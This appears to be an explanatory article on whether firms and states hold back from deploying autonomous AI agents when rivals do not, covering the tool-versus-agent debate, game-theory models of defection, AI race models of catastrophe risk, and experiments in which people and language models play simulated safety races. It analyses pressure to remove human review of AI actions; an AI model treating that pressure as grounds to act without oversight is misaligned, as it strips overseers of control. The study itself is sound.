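# Unilateral restraint and defection when rivals deploy autonomous AI agents

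## Tools, agents and the decision to hold back

Unilateral restraint in the use of artificial intelligence means that one firm or state keeps its AI systems under close human direction while its rivals let theirs act alone. The choice comes up wherever AI can do work that a person used to do or approve, such as paying insurance claims, changing software, trading securities or aiming weapons. Restraint may prevent accidents and keep people in charge. It may also slow a firm or state down or cost it money, and a rival that accepts the risk may take its customers or defeat it in war. Most of the concepts for this problem came from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, long before modern AI. The argument over whether AI can stay a tool at all goes back to about 2011.

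### One claim, handled three ways

Suppose a driver scrapes a wall and sends her insurer photographs and a garage's repair estimate for $900. If the insurer uses AI as a tool, the system reads the policy, compares the estimate with past repairs and drafts a letter. A claims handler then reads the file, makes the decision and releases the payment. With more autonomy, the system pays claims under $1,000 itself and refers larger claims and all proposed refusals to the handler. With the most autonomy, it acts as an agent. It asks the driver for a better photograph, negotiates with the garage, decides, pays or refuses the claim, and moves on to the next file, while a manager reviews the monthly totals.

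*Tool-like AI* answers questions or produces drafts, while a person decides on and carries out each consequential step. An *agent* plans and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. Most real systems fall between the two. A system's *oversight level* is the share of its consequential actions that a person reviews before they take effect. This is 100% for the first version of the claims desk and zero for the last. For the middle version, it depends on how many claims are large or doubtful. The same model could run all three versions with different permissions.

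*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two main reasons for handing a decision to an agent, and either could move the insurer along the scale. The agent may decide better than the person would, or it may decide about as well, possibly worse, for far less money and effort. The second reason weakens the hope that firms will wait until agents are reliable, because an insurer might rationally switch to agents that make more mistakes than its handlers do if the agents are cheap enough.

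### Why tools might lose

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in the early 2010s as a safer form of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver may ignore. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries it out. Because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, Karnofsky expected that they could keep even very capable systems as tools.

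In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that agents would outcompete tools both economically and in intelligence.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human review takes a share *h* of the original time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*), which can never exceed 1/*h*. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each of a trading algorithm's decisions, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the algorithm becomes.

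The same arithmetic applies to the claims desk. Suppose a claim used to take 40 minutes, with 30 spent on reading, assessing and drafting, and 10 on a final check by a person.

| AI makes the other work faster by | Time with the check | Time without it | Advantage of dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.7 times faster |
| 10 times | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.3 times faster |
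| 30 times | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |

The check takes ten minutes in every row, but the relative penalty for keeping it grows as the AI improves. This is the most durable part of Branwen's case, because it predicts that a firm that is content with human review today will face more pressure to drop it later, even if nothing else in its market changes.

However, how much restraint disadvantages a firm depends heavily on whether its rivals compete on speed or on price. A trading firm cannot recover a lost millisecond by hiring more staff, but an insurer can hire more handlers to review claims in parallel. At $42 an hour, a ten-minute review adds $7 to the cost of a $900 repair claim. That expense matters to an insurer, but it is far less damaging than the crippling delay in the trading example.

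Branwen's argument from intelligence is that a system which can choose its own actions also learns better. It can pick the data it most needs, decide how long to compute, and try things that no human example contains. The essay's best example is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it began playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful should match or beat any tool, because it can always decline to act and just answer.

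This half has limited bearing on restraint because it is mostly about how developers train a system. An insurer can buy a model that learned by trial and error and use it only to draft letters. The logical argument also leaves out accidents, although the freedom to act has value only if the system uses it well.

Branwen offers some evidence that human checking can do harm. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, by Branwen's account, the human partners' errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. If human checkers add more mistakes than they catch, restraint adds no safety. But every decision in chess can be judged quickly and without dispute, while a wrongly refused claim may never come to light, so the result probably applies best to work where somebody can score the outcome.

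Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

### The case for bounded services

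K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the premise that buyers pay for services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design, or care for a patient. No single service needs every skill, so developers can supply each one with a bounded system, test its components separately, and use independent systems to look for faults in its proposals. Drexler argues that a general agent that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world would add risk but no compelling value. He also denies that oversight hinders design work, because finding out what people want is part of that work.

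Drexler is arguing against a narrower class of agents than the term covers in everyday commercial use. His bounded services include agents with stable, limited tasks, and the claims system that haggles with garages would probably count as one. He also concedes the point about speed for what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles or trading, where he expects competition to favour direct AI control. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they have higher stakes, vaguer criteria and longer deadlines. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, and picking one need not take long. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. Drexler points out that American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for immediate and overwhelming retaliation.

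So the two writers hardly disagree about a $900 repair. They disagree about whether people can keep real control of larger decisions under competition, such as the insurer's rule for which kinds of claim to refuse. Branwen's essay contains a fair objection to Drexler. Users who trust a tool check it less, and a summary can omit the one drawback that would have changed the reader's mind. A manager who always takes the first option offered still holds formal authority, but her review no longer protects anyone. Drexler's argument works only if the people in charge keep judging what they approve. Neither writer had data on this; both wrote before firms could buy general-purpose agents.

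Firms can already buy autonomous agents, but take-up is uneven. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their firm was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Much AI use is still closer to using a tool than to delegating to an agent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of the American firms using AI last winter used it only to augment tasks. Even among organisations that run autonomous agents, the share that let some software changes go live without human review, or plan to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to a trade-press survey reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production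 changes* (Plumb, 2026).

### Restraint and defection as a game

*Restraint* means choosing to keep AI tool-like, or to keep more human review than would maximise short-run profit or power. Review that pays for itself doesn't count, so an insurer that checks its largest claims because fraud is expensive is not exercising restraint. *Defection* means dropping restraint, whether or not others have already done so. The term comes from game theory and implies no moral judgement. The *autonomy premium* is the gain in cost, speed or output from using agents instead of tool-like AI, before subtracting the cost of accidents.

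Suppose two insurers share a market, and each earns $10 million a year while both keep full review. Switching to agents saves a firm $1 million in wages. If only one switches, its faster payments also attract customers who were worth $3 million in profit to the other. Economists call this *business stealing*, meaning profit that one firm gains only because a rival loses it. If both switch, neither pays faster than the other, so this gain disappears.

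Using agents also creates a *shared hazard*, a risk of disaster that one actor's choice imposes on everyone. Suppose each insurer's agents have a 1% chance per year of corrupting a payment network that both insurers depend on, which would cost each of them $200 million. Each insurer then loses an average of $2 million a year for every insurer that uses agents, including itself. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars with A's first, are as follows.

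| | B keeps restraint | B uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraint** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A uses agents** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

A *best response* is the choice that earns a player the most given what the other player does. If B holds back, A earns $12 million with agents and $10 million without. If B uses agents, A earns $7 million with them and $5 million without. Using agents is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, and the same is true for B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in this game is for both insurers to use agents. Each then earns $7 million, although each would earn $10 million if both could stay with full review. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, but different payoffs could produce other well-known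 games, such as the stag hunt or chicken.

In this example, the incentive to switch comes mainly from business stealing. Without it, an insurer that switched would save $1 million in wages but take on $2 million of extra expected loss, so neither firm would switch. With it, each firm has reason to switch even though doing so leaves the two together $3 million poorer, because most of its gain comes at the expense of its rival, which also bears half of the new risk. This can happen without either firm being reckless or mistaken about the danger. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could create the same problem in markets generally, where adoption can be rational for each firm and each consumer and still produce a poor equilibrium, especially if one party's choices harm others. They do not estimate how often this would happen.

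Few formal models give players the specific choice of whether to hold back from deploying autonomous agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have so far treated AI largely as a tool that firms add to production. Most formal models of rivalry over AI concern its development. Companies or states race to build a powerful system, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In such a model, a limit on autonomy appears as slower development or higher costs. The fit is imperfect, because a firm can limit autonomy in use without slowing research. An AI company could let agents run experiments in its own laboratory but sell customers only a drafting tool. An insurer that refuses to use agents is not in the development race, so it cannot fall behind in it. In cases like these, a race model will tend to overstate the disadvantage of restraint.

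The figures in the insurers' table are also invented, and real ones might lead to the opposite conclusion. A useful model has to show whether giving in is profitable at all after accidents and lost customers, and how large the autonomy premium must be before it is. The table covers only one year. An insurer that takes $3 million of its rival's profit might spend it on better agents and take more the next year, or the rival might catch up within months by buying the same software. Two firms that compete every year can also watch and respond to each other's moves, so each may be able to keep the other restrained by threatening to drop its own restraint.

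## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The two insurers are in a prisoner's dilemma only because of the numbers in their table. With different savings and risks, the same firms could be in a game where mutual trust is enough to keep both restrained, or one where a firm that promises restraint invites its rival to take advantage. Five quantities determine which game they are in.

### Five quantities and four games

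Suppose again that each insurer earns $10 million a year if both hold back. The other amounts are also in millions of dollars a year:

- *g* is the real cost saving from using agents.
- *s* is the profit that a firm with agents takes from a restrained rival.
- *c* is the cost of a firm's own accidents, which it bears alone.
- *d* is the harm that each firm's deployment does to both firms.
- *e* is the extra harm to each firm when both deploy. It is negative if deploying does less damage once the rival has deployed too.

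| Situation | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Lone deployer | 10 + *g* + *s* − *c* − *d* |
| Both hold back | 10 |
| Both deploy | 10 + *g* − *c* − 2*d* − *e* |
| Lone restrainer | 10 − *s* − *d* |

As in the earlier table, the business stealing *s* drops out when both deploy. Four sets of values give four different games.

| Game | *g* | *s* | *c* | *d* | *e* | Lone deployer | Both hold back | Both deploy | Lone restrainer |
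|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 6 |

A firm that deploys against a restrained rival gains *g* + *s* − *c* − *d*. Against a rival that has deployed, it gains the same amount minus *e*. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, calls these two payoff differences "greed" and "fear". In the prisoner's dilemma above, both equal 2. In chicken, greed is 2 and fear is −1. In the stag hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 2.

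If *e* is zero, greed and fear are always equal. Each firm then has the same best choice whatever its rival does, so neither chicken nor the stag hunt can arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simple example. Bill has a blue cap and wants Rose's red one, Rose wants his, and each would most like to own both. Keeping his cap is worth the same to Bill whether or not Rose hands hers over.

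So anyone who describes a rivalry over AI as a stag hunt or a game of chicken is making a claim about *e*, and needs to explain why one side's deployment changes what the other gains by deploying. The same test applies to the arguments over which game the United States and China are playing.

### Promises, trust and threats

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950. In the insurers' version, trust does not help, because A would earn $2 million more by deploying even if it were certain that B would keep a promise to hold back. A contract could work if it carried a penalty of more than $2 million for using agents. Both firms would have reason to sign it, since it would raise their profits from $8 million to $10 million each. Repeated dealings can also change the firms' incentives.

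Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. For the insurers, *e* might be 3 if their agents settle disputed claims with each other and compound each other's errors. A firm whose rival has deployed then earns 6 by holding back and only 5 by deploying too. In the stable outcomes one firm deploys and the other doesn't, so one-sided restraint can last without goodwill, though the restrained firm earns half as much as its rival. Each firm would prefer to be the one that deploys. If A dismisses its claims handlers first and B sees it, B's best reply is to keep its own, but the danger is that both dismiss them at once. If neither can commit first, the equilibrium is for each to deploy with a probability of two thirds, so both deploy four times in nine.

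The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the insurers' version, a lone deployer's accidents are expensive because customers its agents treat badly can move to the firm that still has human handlers. Once both firms use agents, those customers have nowhere better to go. That saves each deployer 3, so a firm whose rival has deployed does better to deploy too. A saving of 1 would not be enough. If the firms saved only because their agents could not break the same payment network twice, *e* would be −1, and a firm facing a deployed rival would earn 6 whether or not it deployed.

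Here the outcome depends on trust, because holding back is a firm's better choice only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. A promise to hold back is weak evidence, because a firm that plans to deploy also has reason to make it, since it earns 9 if its rival holds back and 8 if its rival deploys. Visibly keeping a large staff of claims handlers is more convincing. In chicken, a rival that saw the same commitment would know that it could safely deploy.

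In deadlock, agents save so much money that both firms prefer mutual deployment to mutual restraint, and an agreement to hold back would cost each firm $2 million a year. But the table counts only the two firms' money, and policyholders may lose a great deal from wrongly refused claims. A government that wanted to protect policyholders would have to impose a limit that both firms opposed, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both firms would gain from a limit that bound them equally.

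*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. The last four correspond to the four payoffs: a high profit when both firms hold back, a small loss for a firm that holds back alone, a small gain for a firm that deploys alone and a bad result when both deploy. Trust is the firm's estimate of what its rival will do. If *q* is the chance that the rival deploys, the expected gain from deploying is *g* + *s* − *c* − *d* − *qe*. Trust therefore affects a single decision only through *e*. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with no interaction between their risks, two firms would both deploy even if they trusted each other completely.

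### People in a simulated race

Payoffs alone do not show how people will act. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

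Unsafe also paid more in each round. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

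A single round of this game is a deadlock, because two Unsafe players earn 2 each and two Safe players earn only 1 each. Over a whole race, the accumulated risk can make mutual Safe play better. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each, which is half the prize plus 1 per round. Two who always choose Unsafe would expect 68 each if there were no setbacks. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual Safe play becomes better for both once the maximum risk passes about 13%. From about 52% to 92%, mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe play are both equilibria for players who stick to one choice throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following expected earnings for such players.

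| Maximum risk | Lone Unsafe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Lone Safe | Game | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

On this reckoning, none of the three treatments was a prisoner's dilemma, which would have needed a maximum risk between about 13% and 52%.

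Both preregistered predictions failed. Participants did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. Unsafe play was modestly but significantly higher in the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later. People responded surprisingly little to the stakes. At 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about a ninth of what two players who always chose Safe would. Distrust is a poor explanation, because a player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe needed to see only a 3% chance that the rival would always play Safe to do better with Safe. An occasional Unsafe round made sense, since a lead of half a step wins the prize at little risk, but that hardly accounts for choosing Unsafe more than half the time.

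The rival's last move was the best predictor in the main analysis. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This estimate came from an exploratory analysis. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

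The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this association was only just significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

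The most useful result for firms is that people facing the same rules reacted to each other at least as much as to the size of the danger. The experiment cannot show that competition causes risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. It also left out the shared hazard, since an Unsafe player endangered only their own winnings, making *d* zero. An insurer's board would have far more money at stake than these participants and would have to answer to lawyers and regulators.

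### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models and compared the first five rounds with the human data. The average share of Unsafe choices was 56% for people, 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was therefore close to the human one, but it played in different patterns. A clustering program identified eleven common patterns in the races, all of which occurred among the human players. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices were close to those with the highest expected earnings and far more consistent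 than the human players' choices.

Small changes to the instructions could affect play more than strategy did. In the models that the researchers tested this way, describing the company's executive as very bold rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main study may not share this problem, but it shows that a model can make plausible moves in a game it is not following. A simulation with such players is weak evidence about how managers would behave, and Pham and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested.

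For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned entries from a public database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each built on one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The researchers asked 15 language models what to do and counted how often the two sides' choices produced the highest total payoff.

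The models reached that outcome in 61% of all scenarios, including 77% in chicken, 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt score is low given that mutual restraint is stable there and each side needs only enough confidence in the other to hold back. Results varied widely between models. On identical prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time.

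The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested move in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

Cobben and colleagues also tested several remedies on six of the models by adding text to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of best outcomes across all games by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped a little overall, but in chicken they raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6% of cases to 26% and 38% respectively. Models that learned the other side would give way often pressed ahead, which is the weakness of promised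 restraint in chicken, and disaster resulted when both sides did this at once.

These scores probably make the models look better than they are, because in the main results each one played against itself. Two copies of one system tend to reason alike, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can themselves lead language models to cooperate. Rival firms cannot count on their agents being similar. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

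Each scenario was also a single decision, and the models advised a decision-maker instead of acting themselves. The advisory role makes the benchmark more relevant to firms in one respect, because managers can ask a language model whether to match a rival's use of agents. The advice may depend on which model they ask and on whether they describe the situation in words or provide a table of expected profits.

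## How large an advantage from autonomy triggers defection

The $3 million that a firm with agents takes from its rival in the insurers' game was an assumption. A real firm would have to estimate that figure from the autonomy premium, and the same premium lets a firm take far more from its rivals in some markets than in others. An insurer that settles claims 10% faster may attract a few extra customers, while a trading firm that reacts 10% faster may win almost every trade.

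Economists describe this link with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns rivals' relative strength into their chances of winning a prize. In the best-known version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a rival with strength *x* beats one with strength *y* with probability *x*^*m*/(*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*). The exponent *m* is the contest's *decisiveness*, which sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A rival that is 10% stronger wins 51% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 52% if it is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 99% if it is 50. If no firm takes the whole market, the formula can instead give each firm's share of the profit.

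### The threshold for two equal rivals

Suppose the two insurers compete for the $20 million a year that they now split equally. Agents multiply a firm's strength by 1 + *a*, so a firm that deploys alone expects a share of (1 + *a*)^*m*/((1 + *a*)^*m* + 1). The cost of deploying, as a fraction of the prize, is now *q*. In the insurers' first table, a firm's own accidents cost it $1 million more than it saved in wages, which makes *q* 5%.

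Deploying alone pays if it raises the firm's share from one half to more than one half plus *q*. Solving for *a* gives the threshold premium:

*a*\* = ((½ + *q*)/(½ − *q*))^(1/*m*) − 1

For small costs this is roughly 4*q*/*m*.

| Net accident cost (*q*) | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the prize | 8% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% of the prize | 49% | 22% | 4% |
| 20% of the prize | 444% | 133% | 18% |

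The same accident cost can therefore deter defection in one market and barely deter it in another. At *m* = 0.5, an insurer facing a 5% cost would hold back even if agents made it 40% stronger. At *m* = 5, it would defect if they made it just over 4% stronger. Stealing the $3 million of business in the original table would require an 86% advantage at *m* = 1 but only 13% at *m* = 5.

The threshold is the same if the rival has already deployed, because the firm then compares one half minus *q* with the smaller share it would keep by holding back. Above the threshold, the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. The harm that each firm's agents do to the other is not in the formula, so making accidents worse for a rival does not discourage defection.

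In two extreme cases, the size of the premium doesn't affect a firm's decision. If *q* is one half or more, no premium is large enough to make the firm defect. If agents save more in wages than they cost in accidents, the firm will deploy them even if they win it no customers.

### Accident costs and more rivals

The formula treats accident costs as fixed, like the cost of repairing one corrupted payment network. But many accident costs grow with the business, since a firm that handles more claims will wrongly refuse more of them. Suppose a deployer loses 10% of whatever it wins, which is again 5% of the whole prize if it has half the market. At *m* = 1, a firm now needs a premium of 25% to gain from deploying against a restrained rival, because it also pays for accidents on the business it gains. Against a rival that has already deployed, it needs only 22%. Between these figures the firms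 are in a stag hunt. If a deployer loses 40% of what it wins, the stag hunt range widens to between 133% and 400%.

The same thresholds apply if each deployer has a 10% or 40% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the whole prize for both firms. The risk of a large disaster can thus make mutual restraint stable, provided that a firm that defects would lose its own winnings too.

The type of cost also determines what happens as more firms enter. The thresholds below assume that one firm deploys while its equal rivals all hold back, and that *m* = 1.

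| Number of firms | Fixed cost of 5% of the prize | Cost of 10% of the firm's own winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 24% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | 14% |
| 10 | 59% | 12.5% |

In a crowded market each firm starts with a small share, and a given premium adds less to it. This makes defection harder to justify if the cost of accidents is fixed, but defection becomes easier if that cost shrinks with the firm's share, because rivals hold nearly all the customers. With five firms and a fixed cost, the last holdout would deploy only at a premium of at least 42%, so between 33% and 42% some firms would deploy and others would not.

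### Knowing where rivals stand

These calculations assume that the rivals start level and know it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of AI competition in which rivals differ in skill and may not know by how much.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing. *Enmity* measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

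If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the runner-up's is 1.2. With an enmity of 1, the runner-up would give up all safety to win, so the leader must cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake. Because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, it gains nothing by trading a 60% chance of the rival's success for a 30% chance of its own.

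Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

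Teams have less incentive to cut safety when they don't know how they compare with their rivals. The contest is winner-take-all, which is equivalent to unlimited decisiveness, but a small cut in safety gives such a team only a slightly better chance of winning. The team also bears the extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. By contrast, a team that knows a rival is just behind can see how little safety it must give up to stay ahead.

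The ranking of private and public knowledge is less reliable. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with skimping on safety. Extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

Sharing the prize weakens the race by reducing enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values the donations as highly as its own success, enmity falls by half. A leader that could maintain a safety level of 0.3 can then maintain 0.6. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so no firm is the only one committed to sharing its prize. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm rich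 enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay.

### A race with a calendar

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) replaced the winner-take-all rule with a less extreme contest and modeled it over time. Three AI companies pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. In this model, companies show restraint by slowing their research rather than by controlling their agents more closely.

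If all three companies spend 50% on research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys every company's payoff. Slower companies arrive later, but their safety researchers have more time to reduce the danger at each stage.

A *logit* contest determines who wins the commercial prize. A company that arrives after *T* months has a weight of exp(−κ*T*), and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter, and κ, the contest's sensitivity to a head start, corresponds to decisiveness. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals that arrive together would win 55% of the time, instead of the third it would win with no lead.

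The central calculation asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Three amounts enter for *N* equal companies:

- Waiting a month costs a company *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. Gan assumes 0.25%.
- Waiting also lowers its chance of winning, at a cost of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, which Gan assumes is half. With three companies this comes to 2.5%.
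- If a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by *V*, a delay by one company reduces it by only *V*/*N*, since each company's research creates an equal part of the danger.

A company stops slowing down when its benefit equals its costs. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, which is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the companies wait together and none falls behind, so delay is worthwhile as long as it removes more danger than *r*, or 0.25% a month. For a racing company to wait, a month's delay must therefore remove 33 times as much danger. Danger is measured here as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the period, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 139%.

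| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Arriving first wins no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the decisiveness lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, while doubling it adds only 6, mainly because the companies reach their research spending limit. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. That figure overstates the contest's separate contribution, because the two causes of the race multiply each other. If companies first had to count all the danger they create, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap.

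Extra safety work reduces the danger, but companies respond by going faster, which cancels part of the reduction. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety, those racing would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

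### One company holds back

Gan also fixes one company's research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. A fall from 75% to 57% would still be large by the standards of most safety measures, and the rivals also slow down somewhat. With a smaller prize, though, a slight slowdown by one company would lead the others to speed up.

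Under the assumptions in Gan's formulas, a company that cuts research to 0.06%, the level that is best for all three companies together, arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe, while each rival's roughly doubles. If the company cuts research to 10% instead, it keeps about a 20% chance of the prize and loses only 1% or 2% of its expected payoff, or about 5% if its rivals don't slow down in response.

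Both the hurdle and the research share rise with the number of companies. At the baseline settings, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, and the research share rises from 11% to 50% to the limit of 95%. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rose in every case that Gan calculated, up to five companies.

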